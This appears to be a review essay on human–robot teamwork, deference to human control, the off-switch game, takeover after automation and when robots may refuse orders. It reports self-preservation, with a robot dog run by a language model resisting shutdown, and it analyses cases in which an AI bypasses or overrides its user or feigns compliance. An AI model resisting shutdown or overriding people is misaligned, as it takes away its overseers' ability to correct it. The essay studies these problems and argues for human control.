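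We guess what a colleague is thinking by asking what we would think in the same position. This works well among people, but Klein and colleagues warned that it usually fails with machines. Medical diagnosis offers some support for this. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors. So a doctor who imagines her own likely mistakes will get a poor guide to the AI's. But people can still form a mental model of a machine by watching what it does and how things turn out.

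The conclusion also assumes that changing the machine is better than the alternatives. A factory can instead put the robot behind a fence, so that nobody depends on its next move, or train the workers. Training is realistic for an operator who uses the same robot arm every day, but not for a patient who meets a delivery robot once. Designers also face a conflict between helpfulness and predictability. A robot that adapts to each person's way of working may become harder to predict, and people may then hesitate to adapt to it.

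Even if every step of the argument holds, it does not show that robots should defer to people. Directability among teammates is mutual, and two colleagues can redirect each other without either being in charge. The case for giving the person the final say also needs Murphy and Woods's point that people are responsible for the result.

### Coactive design

Advice such as "be a good team player" gives a programmer little to implement. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which shares Bradshaw and Feltovich as authors with the ten challenges, offers a method for turning it into specifications. The method starts from interdependence, meaning the relationships partners use to manage what they need from each other. A dependency is hard if the job is impossible without help, and soft if help would make the work faster or more reliable. Warnings and remarks like "I'm running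 late" serve soft dependencies, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling these well separates great teams from good ones.

Meeting one dependency often creates another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation needs a way to direct the dog. Once a ward relies on a robot to deliver medicines, the nurses need to know when it will arrive and how to send it elsewhere.

To support interdependence, designers have to provide three things:

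- Observability: partners can see the relevant parts of each other's status, and of what each knows about the team, task and surroundings.
- Predictability: each partner's actions are foreseeable enough for the others to rely on when planning their own.
- Directability: partners can influence each other, whether by command, suggestion or warning.

These correspond closely to the rules on reporting, predictable behaviour and deference, except that all three apply to the people as well as the robots. Designers should aim for just enough of each to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

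Designers using the method make a table that divides the job into subtasks, lists the abilities each one needs, and rates how well each partner could perform it or help with it. In one example, a robot built by the researcher Terrence Fong could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through them. A person could judge this from a picture, but for them to help, the obstacle has to be observable to them, their answer has to direct the robot, and the robot has to ask predictably before it proceeds. Fong's robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer, and decided for itself if nobody answered in time.

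### The robot and the fire hose

Johnson and colleagues applied the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency contest to develop robots for disaster response. The first phase, in 2013, took place in simulation. Operators guided a humanoid robot through three tasks, which were crossing rough ground, driving a car, and connecting a fire hose and turning on the water. Each task had five versions. Messages took at least half a second to pass through the network, and teams that sent less data ranked higher, a rule intended to encourage autonomy. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) accepted the penalty for sending data so that the operator could stay involved. It placed first among 26 teams with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

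The robot could not recognise the hose, but the operator easily could. So the team gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into place on a three-dimensional map that the robot and operator shared. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose visibly slid away from the real one, and the operator dragged it back. A virtual arm let the operator try out a movement before the robot made it, and turned from green to red if the real arm could not reach. Operators used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

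The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements as a script and playing it back. The grasp kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and automatic playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. The engineers then made the script run one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. This let the operator spot an error, but the only remedy was to abandon the script and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs in the contest, the team used 50 scripts, half of which needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

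The contest result alone is weak support for the method, because the team may have succeeded through good engineering rather than good design. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The history of the script is better evidence, since the same team improved the same task by restoring observability and then directability. Later phases of the contest offer some further support. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, report that the team finished first or second in all three phases. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), based on 20 of the 23 teams in the 2015 finals, links better performance to a balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's.

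### Fourteen design heuristics

A group at Ohio State University has tried to make this research usable by people who have never read it. *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023) lists ten preliminary requirements for machines. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) develops the work into fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb for designing and inspecting a system. The researchers drew on 120 articles and revised the list after two rounds of trials. In the first, eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs. In the second, thirteen others each scored two technologies on a later version, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied).

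Several heuristics match the five rules closely. One is titled "Defer to People", and another is that automation should be predictable. Two concern explanations. A global explanation covers how the system generally turns data into decisions, and a local one covers the decision at hand. The rest mostly concern displays, such as how to make alarms easy to tell apart.

Under the heuristic on deference, Jalaeian and colleagues want people to have an override button, and they also want designs that keep a machine's suggestions from unduly swaying people's judgement. A related heuristic is that people must have enough spare time to step in, because otherwise they bear responsibility for actions they could not have controlled. The cautionary example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

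A machine often cannot tell that its picture of the world is wrong. Mud on a self-driving car's sensors, for example, may make a clear road appear full of obstacles, and the car would detect no fault to report. Another heuristic, which Jalaeian and colleagues recommend, is to display the machine's interpretation beside other information about the scene so that a person can notice any mismatch. A search robot could show its map over the live camera feed, much as the IHMC team's display did with the hose.

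The practitioners' comments improved the wording and use of the heuristics, but they are not evidence that systems designed with the heuristics perform better. Jalaeian and colleagues say that this still needs to be tested.

### Teammates or tools

Critics of the teamwork approach object that a machine cannot enter an agreement as a person does. Klein and colleagues largely accepted this. They thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact, but suggested that machines might one day take part as a young child or a novice does, with a limited grasp of what is going on. Some of the limits they had in mind, such as taking language too literally, have since become much less severe.

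The part about commitment has changed less, since a robot still cannot answer for its conduct as a person can. One reply is that partners depend on how people behave under the compact, and engineers can build much of that behavior into a machine. A delivery robot can announce that it is abandoning its round even if it has promised nothing. The commitment then belongs to the hospital and the manufacturer, who can be held to it.

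Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, rejects the comparison with teammates altogether. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he names Johnson and colleagues when he denies that computers are "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks designers who stop seeing computers as partners are more likely to use what computers do differently from people, such as advanced sensing, and to keep responsibility clear.

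Shneiderman's main target is a ten-level scale of automation, published in 1978, on which more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends high levels of both for most complex tasks. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated yet gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. He makes exceptions for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which need to act without waiting for a person, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. Human control can also be excessive, which is why an aircraft's reverse thrust stays locked until sensors in the landing gear detect that the plane is on the ground.

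Johnson and Vera (2019) defend the teamwork approach in *No AI Is an Island*, arguing that an AI system's ability to work in a team should shape which capabilities developers give it and how they build them. On this view, a designer cannot finish the robot first and add the controls afterwards, and the IHMC team's first script shows what can go wrong.

In practice the two sides often recommend the same design. The virtual arm combined extensive automation with extensive operator control, as Shneiderman recommends, although its designers regarded the robot as a teammate. The two sides differ more over initiative. A search robot built as a teammate might question the crew's choice of route and propose another goal. A robot built on Shneiderman's approach would be more likely to have a display that lets the crew compare routes, with locks against the most dangerous commands. The five rules draw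 on both views, since they require the robot to volunteer information and reasons but leave authority with people.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The case for teamwork would be weaker if people and machines did better apart. Most experiments on this question involve AI that gives advice or produces text, and few involve robots. Researchers call the result augmentation when the combination does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

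*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In the bird and hotel-review tasks below, for instance, researchers measured the accuracy of people, of an AI system, and of people who saw the AI's answer. To compare different kinds of task, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by about half a standard deviation.

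The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the data and update the analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results for generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The pattern is the same in both:

| Comparison | 2024 review, mostly older AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
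| Combination against people alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

On average, then, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two partners would have done alone. The newer figures have their own weaknesses. Few of the studies tested the AI by itself, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that newer ones have replaced.

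Results in the 2024 review varied widely around the averages. Combinations showed synergy when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and losses when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the losses come partly from people having a poor mental model of the machine.

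Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, which seems to count against the rule on giving reasons. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found a possible cause. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people got explanations without that feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimated effect was positive (*g* = 0.30), though it rests on 24 effect sizes and its uncertainty range includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes. Still, it suggests that people need to see how a machine's decisions turn out before its reasons can help them decide when to rely on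 it.

How people and AI divide the work seems to matter too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. The 2026 review found more augmentation and more synergy where there was some division of labour, although it too compares different studies and cannot prove that the division was the cause. Some combinations succeed without any interaction. In the diagnosis study described by the Max Planck Society, the gains came from pooling separate human and AI answers, whose errors partly cancelled out.

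Much of the work that people share with robots falls outside these comparisons. To measure synergy, researchers need a task that the person and the AI can each attempt alone, and the 2024 review left out tasks that need both. When a worker and a robot arm fit a heavy housing, neither may be able to do the job alone, since the worker cannot hold the housing up and the arm cannot drive in the bolts.

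## Deferring to human control

Under the deference rule, a hospital delivery robot goes where the nurse in charge of a ward sends it, changes its route when she corrects it and stops when she tells it to. Murphy and Woods argued for giving her the final say because people are responsible for the result. Game theory offers a second argument, that a robot unsure of what people want can often serve them better by letting them decide. This second argument is weaker when people judge badly, and their authority is of little use if they get control too late to act.

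### Obeying, stopping and giving way

Obedience, meaning carrying out the literal order, is narrower than deference. If a nurse sends a robot to a room that closed this morning, an obedient robot drives to the locked door, while a deferential one can ask whether she meant the room's new location and then do what she says. A robot that carries out every order exactly still defers badly if it accepts no correction until it has finished the job. A robot can even openly refuse an order and be deferential, as long as people can still stop or overrule it.

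A stop button works whether or not the robot's program cooperates. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore model a machine's decision to comply separately from the shutdown itself, since a person may simply pull the plug. Having a button is not enough for control, however. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. They set three conditions:

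- The machine shuts down whenever a person asks it to.
- The machine makes sure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would, on the information they have, be worse than stopping.
- The machine is cautious, meaning that people can shut it down at any time without ending up worse off on average than some neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that a machine meeting all three conditions will, on average, leave the person no worse off than that neutral level. Without the condition about caution, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a factory robot arm drops a heavy housing when the worker presses stop, the arm has complied, but the worker can't safely press the button while standing underneath.

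A delivery robot that pulls aside for a visitor in a corridor is avoiding a collision, as it would with an empty trolley. It is not deferring to the visitor, who gains no control over where the robot goes next.

### Whom to defer to

Several people may want different things from the same robot. In *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), which reports the views of staff in senior living communities, all but one of the caregivers wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought that a nurse manager would need to program its priorities, but that it should also respond to caregivers' needs as they came up. Another expected caregivers to stop the robot if it malfunctioned and show it the right way to do the job.

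These answers suggest that authority should depend on the decision as well as the person's rank. The nurse manager can settle the week's priorities, but the caregiver who sees the robot rolling towards a spill has to be able to stop it at once. The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly lets one control position direct a machine and several stop it. If a machine is cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense, an unnecessary stop does little harm, so it is reasonable to let many people stop it. Directing it wrongly can do more damage, so fewer people should be able to direct it.

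A robot also has duties that the people around it did not assign. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers represent hierarchies of responsibility, covering how responsible each person or machine is for a task and how a robot ranks its own tasks. A robot carrying blood to an operating theatre could then postpone a ward's request for clean sheets while still recognising that the ward may make requests.

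Ranks don't help when two people of equal standing disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people and tries to maximise the sum of their benefits while learning what each one wants. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here. According to one, when there are three or more possible outcomes, people can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences under any voting rule in which no single voter always decides. On a ward, nurses might learn to mark every request urgent. The paper explores a partial remedy, in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect them, so they lose something by making a misleading choice. Letting one manager decide also removes the incentive, but everyone else then depends on that manager's judgement.

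Current AI has difficulty even recognising who wants what. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested vision-language models controlling a simulated household robot in 750 scored episodes. All the leading models did worst in episodes that involved managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. The researchers had added those episodes because early tests suggested a weakness there, so the low scores partly reflect a deliberately hard test.

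### The off-switch game

A robot can resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, being switched off would make it fail. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

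In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely its different values are. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to benefit the person. Without asking, the best it can do on average is the larger of *E*[*U*], the expected value of acting, and 0. If it waits, a fully rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative. The result is the larger of *U* and 0 in every case, so the gain from deferring is:

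*E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0)

This gain can never be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both *E*[*U*] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the action has some chance of being good and some chance of being bad.

Suppose a search robot could pull a beam aside. With probability 0.8 this opens a route to a survivor, worth +10, and with probability 0.2 it brings down rubble, worth −20. The rescue crew can tell which will happen.

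| What the robot does | Beam is safe to move (0.8) | Beam is holding up rubble (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a crew that never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Waits for a crew that errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

Waiting doubles the average from 4 to 8 because the crew knows when the action would do harm and blocks it in just those cases. If lightning triggered the off switch instead, and was equally likely to do so in good and bad cases, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. So a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it treats the person's decision as evidence about *U*.

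### How well people have to judge

If the crew has the same probability *e* of blocking a good action as of allowing a bad one, waiting yields an average of 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This exceeds 4, the robot's average from acting on its own, only when *e* is below 1/3. Waiting yields 5 with a crew that is wrong a quarter of the time, but only 2 with a crew that decides by coin toss.

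The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot were 99% sure that moving the beam was safe, acting alone would yield 9.7 and waiting would yield 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it would defer only to a crew that erred less than about 2% of the time. Deferring so rarely is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot will ignore people when it most needs correcting.

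Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is:

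σ² × *E*[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow the action's value. It shrinks when the robot expects a large benefit or harm and the person often overrules it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot as uncertain as possible has a drawback, since a robot that underrates its own knowledge proposes worse actions. In their simulations, this drawback was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

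The game also leaves out the demands on people's attention. If the time lost to each question in the beam example reduced the value of waiting by *c*, waiting would be the better choice only when 8 − 12*e* − *c* was more than 4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the neglected problem of when to use limited human oversight.

A more basic limitation is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a machine is a difficult open problem, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. Carey and Everitt add that a robot with mistaken starting assumptions about people's values may ignore the instructions that should correct it. The result also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with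 other sources might disable its switch and learn more before deciding.

Robots controlled by language models may not reason like the robot in the game. In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown. Researchers dispute how far unclear instructions cause such behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance disappeared once shutdown had explicit priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that clarity mattered but that models also differed substantially.

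### The price of literal obedience

In the off-switch game, the person only approves or blocks the robot's actions. But people usually give robots orders, and a robot can use a series of orders to learn what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always carries out the literal order with one that uses past orders to estimate the person's preferences and then does what seems best.

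Milli and colleagues defined a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the average extra value it produces compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any positive advantage requires some disobedience. They proved that if a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better than one that always obeys. Over many orders, the person's mistakes partly cancel out and the robot's estimate of their preferences improves. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best available action. If a person makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain a larger advantage, but it learns more slowly.

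All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of human preferences, which it almost certainly won't. In the simulations, each action had ten features that might matter to the person, and the researchers varied how many the robot took into account. A robot that considered too few features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

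A robot can wrongly override an order if its model leaves out something that matters to the person giving it. Suppose a hospital delivery robot's model includes only travel time and battery use, and a nurse sends it the long way round to avoid waking patients. No combination of preferences about time and battery makes the long route best, so the robot is certain that the order is a mistake and takes the short route past the sleeping patients. If the model also included noise, even alongside irrelevant features such as floor polish and door colour, the robot could allow for the possibility that the nurse was right.

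Milli and colleagues therefore favour robots that err towards obedience for now, though they think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. They suggest giving robots models with more features than seem necessary. They also recommend estimating preferences by maximum likelihood, which means picking those that would make the person's orders most probable. A robot using this method will follow a person's first order as long as some preferences it can represent would make that order best. The robot will also choose the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

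The method can also help a robot detect that its model is inadequate. In one simulation, the robot obeyed its first ten orders unconditionally and checked, for each one, whether it would have complied if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Robots with this safeguard did better when their models were missing features and no worse when no features were missing.

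The evidence comes from simulated people whose mistakes follow a simple formula, whereas real people's mistakes are more systematic. Still, the recommendation does not depend on exact numbers, because a robot that disobeys without good reason can do much worse than if it had followed its orders, while one that obeys unnecessarily only misses the chance to do better.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

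In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but a rescue robot can feel a wall shaking that nobody outside can see. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that such private information can give a robot a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

Their example is an AI assistant that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is of a legacy or modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

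| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so the user blocks the code, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user allows it. The two then average 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The four combinations then yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4.

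The assistant bypasses the user in half the cases, and both are better off by their shared measure. This is partly because the user can now infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

Garber and colleagues also proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can report everything it has observed. This is a strong argument for pairing deference with good reporting. But giving the user only a little more information, or letting the assistant send only a few more messages, can sometimes mean that the assistant defers less under the best joint strategy. Garber and colleagues leave open how common these cases are in practice. They also caution that the value an assistant maximises may not capture everything the user cares about, so a strategy that scores better without oversight is not always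 one the user would want.

One response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine several goals in strict order of priority, somewhat like Asimov's laws, and proves that such a machine will accept shutdown in an adapted version of the same game.

### Why people take over badly

Giving people the final say helps only if they can use it. In a transfer of control, a task or the authority over it passes between robot and person. This often happens when the robot meets something it can't handle, and a person who has not been paying attention is poorly prepared to take over at that point.

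People who supervise an automated system tend to drop "out of the loop", so they struggle to understand what is happening and take back control when the system does something unexpected. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) attribute the problem to complacency and declining vigilance, and link it to mind wandering during monotonous work.

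People who take over from a robot may have lost some of their skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation, since machines meant to improve human performance can erode it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447. In 2009 the plane's automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes.

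The best measurements of takeover time come from conditionally automated cars, in which drivers may read or watch videos but must take over when alerted. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The mean is a poor guide for designers because the distribution has a long tail of drivers who respond slowly. It also depends on the setting, and was only 1.14 seconds in data from four manufacturers' vehicles.

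A driver who has just taken the controls may not yet be in full control of the car. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two simulator experiments and found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their steering and speed, while their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle. In an earlier study they describe, about a quarter of drivers kept straying from their lane for more than five minutes after taking over.

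Cars that require constant supervision have similar problems. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the automatic steering reached its limits in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. In another scenario, the car braked for no reason. Drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received the information a car's manual would provide. An override is of little use if people can't recall how to use it in the second or two when they need it.

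Some cars wait too long to ask the driver to take over. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request came on average about half a second before the car left its lane. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people still tend to hold the driver responsible, even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided. This undermines the argument that people should have the final say because they are responsible.

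### What a smooth handover needs

The simplest requirement is that the person has enough time to take over. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* divides a takeover into three stages: reacting to the warning, getting hold of the controls and stabilising the car. The time available is the distance to the hazard, minus a safety margin, divided by the car's speed. If the three stages would take longer than that, the car must reduce the danger itself, for example by braking.

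A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a hazard 250 metres ahead has about 7 seconds before it comes within a 50-metre margin of the hazard. Experiments commonly allow drivers about this long to take over, and the average takeover time is only 2.7 seconds. But Gruden and colleagues measured another eight to ten seconds for stabilising, which brings the total to about 11 to 13 seconds. This sum is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that the car should start slowing when it asks the driver to take over.

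Liang and colleagues recommend adapting the time allowance to the driver and situation by predicting how long the takeover will take and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended allowances ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. Results improve as the allowance grows but then gradually get worse, because a driver who sees no hazard may take a very early request for a false alarm.

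Time helps only if someone suitable is ready to take over. Murphy and Woods's law on handing over control implies that the robot's makers or operators have to decide beforehand who that is. They also have to keep that person in practice. Since the crash of flight 447, aviation guidelines have recommended that pilots regularly fly by hand. The person also needs to know what the robot was doing and why it is handing over control, and should preferably get a warning before the robot reaches its limits.

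The robot should keep the situation safe until the person has control. This is easier for many robots than for a car on a motorway. A search robot can usually stop where it is while the operator studies the camera picture, although he or she may need longer than a driver to make sense of an unfamiliar scene. A robot arm that can no longer align a heavy housing should hold it still, ask the worker to take over, and keep supporting the weight until the worker confirms that the bolts are in. If nobody answers, the arm should keep holding the housing or lower it onto a support, and never release it just because the request has timed out.

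## When a robot should refuse an order

A guide dog follows its handler's commands but sometimes has to disobey one. At a kerb, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn across its path or run the lights, and if one is coming, it stays put until the way is clear. The Seeing Eye, America's oldest guide dog school, calls this skill intelligent disobedience and describes the training in *Seeing Eye Dogs*. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) traces the term to the school's early years, when trainers expected complete obedience from protection dogs. The school's head trainer, Jack Humphrey, told instructors to give commands in a warm tone, so that the dog would take them as requests to follow if it was safe.

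Guide dogs make mistakes too. In *She's a dog at the end of the day*, one owner describes a dog that refused "forward" twice because of a car, but others found their dogs unpredictable in traffic and blamed fear, distraction or being close to home. Unlike a robot, a dog cannot give its reason for refusing, so a handler who cannot see the road has no easy way to tell a careful dog from a frightened one.

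### What counts as a refusal

A robot refuses when it openly declines an order and gives a reason, while leaving people able to stop or overrule it. An arm that halts because a motor has failed is not refusing. Nor is a delivery robot that promises to bring medicine in ten minutes, though the delay has the same effect as a refusal if the patient needs it now. A robot might also say "okay" and then do nothing, but Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, warn that this raises problems of deception and gives people a false mental model of the robot. Resisting shutdown, as the robot dog in Palisade Research's experiment sometimes did, also falls outside this definition, because it takes control away from people.

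Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions for a robot to settle before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to, and whether the action would break any norm. Hardly anyone objects to a robot declining a task it cannot do, and most of the controversy is about the questions on roles and norms.

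In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface. When a person ordered it to walk forward, it declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. In the program, a robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no rule permits it to decline. One rule lets it decline any action that might harm someone, including itself. The program treated the promise as an exception to the assumption that stepping off an edge causes harm, so the robot no longer had grounds to decline. The robot's explanation had shown the person what information would change its decision. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, so a false promise would also have made it walk.

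### The case for refusing

The argument for refusing an order that the robot is able to carry out has four premises:

1. The order would cause harm or defeat the person's own aim.
2. The robot knows something relevant that the person does not.
3. There is no time to ask.
4. The person can still overrule or stop the robot.

All four premises hold for a smart drill imagined by Mayol-Cuevas (2022) in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*. The drill has the building's floor plans and stops before it hits a pipe. The bit would reach the pipe before the user could answer a question. A user who knows the pipe is disused could override the stop. Other cases meet only some of the four premises.

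*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot might drop the load on someone, and it may be able to measure the weight, which the supervisor can only guess. The robot has plenty of time to ask, but no answer would make the crate lighter. Having time to ask therefore matters only when an answer could change the decision. The robot should decline and offer another way to do the job, such as fetching a dolly.

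Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, consider a resident who asks a robot for a knife. They think the request may conflict with safety outside the kitchen or dining room, and that even in the dining room the robot should take it seriously if the resident has a mental condition. But harm is only a possibility, and the robot doesn't know what the knife is for. It should ask the resident or call a nurse, because refusing everyone with a diagnosis would prevent many harmless people from cutting their own food.

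A longer example from Paster and colleagues shows how a robot can misjudge someone's aim. Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, wants to relax and asks for a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke, which the home forbids, and declines. Paster and colleagues concede that the bag might hold a phone, and that their method assumes Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke. If so, refusing does not serve his aim, and the honest reason to give him is the home's rule.

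Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. Here the passenger has the crucial knowledge and there is little time to discuss it, so only the power to overrule the taxi prevents a bad outcome.

### Mirsky's levels of disobedience

How far a robot may depart from its orders depends partly on how much it does alone. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and gives an example of disobedience at each:

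| Level of autonomy | Example |
|---|---|
| L0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| L1: support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user dismissed the suggestion |
| L2: occasional | A robot vacuum refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path |
| L3: limited | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
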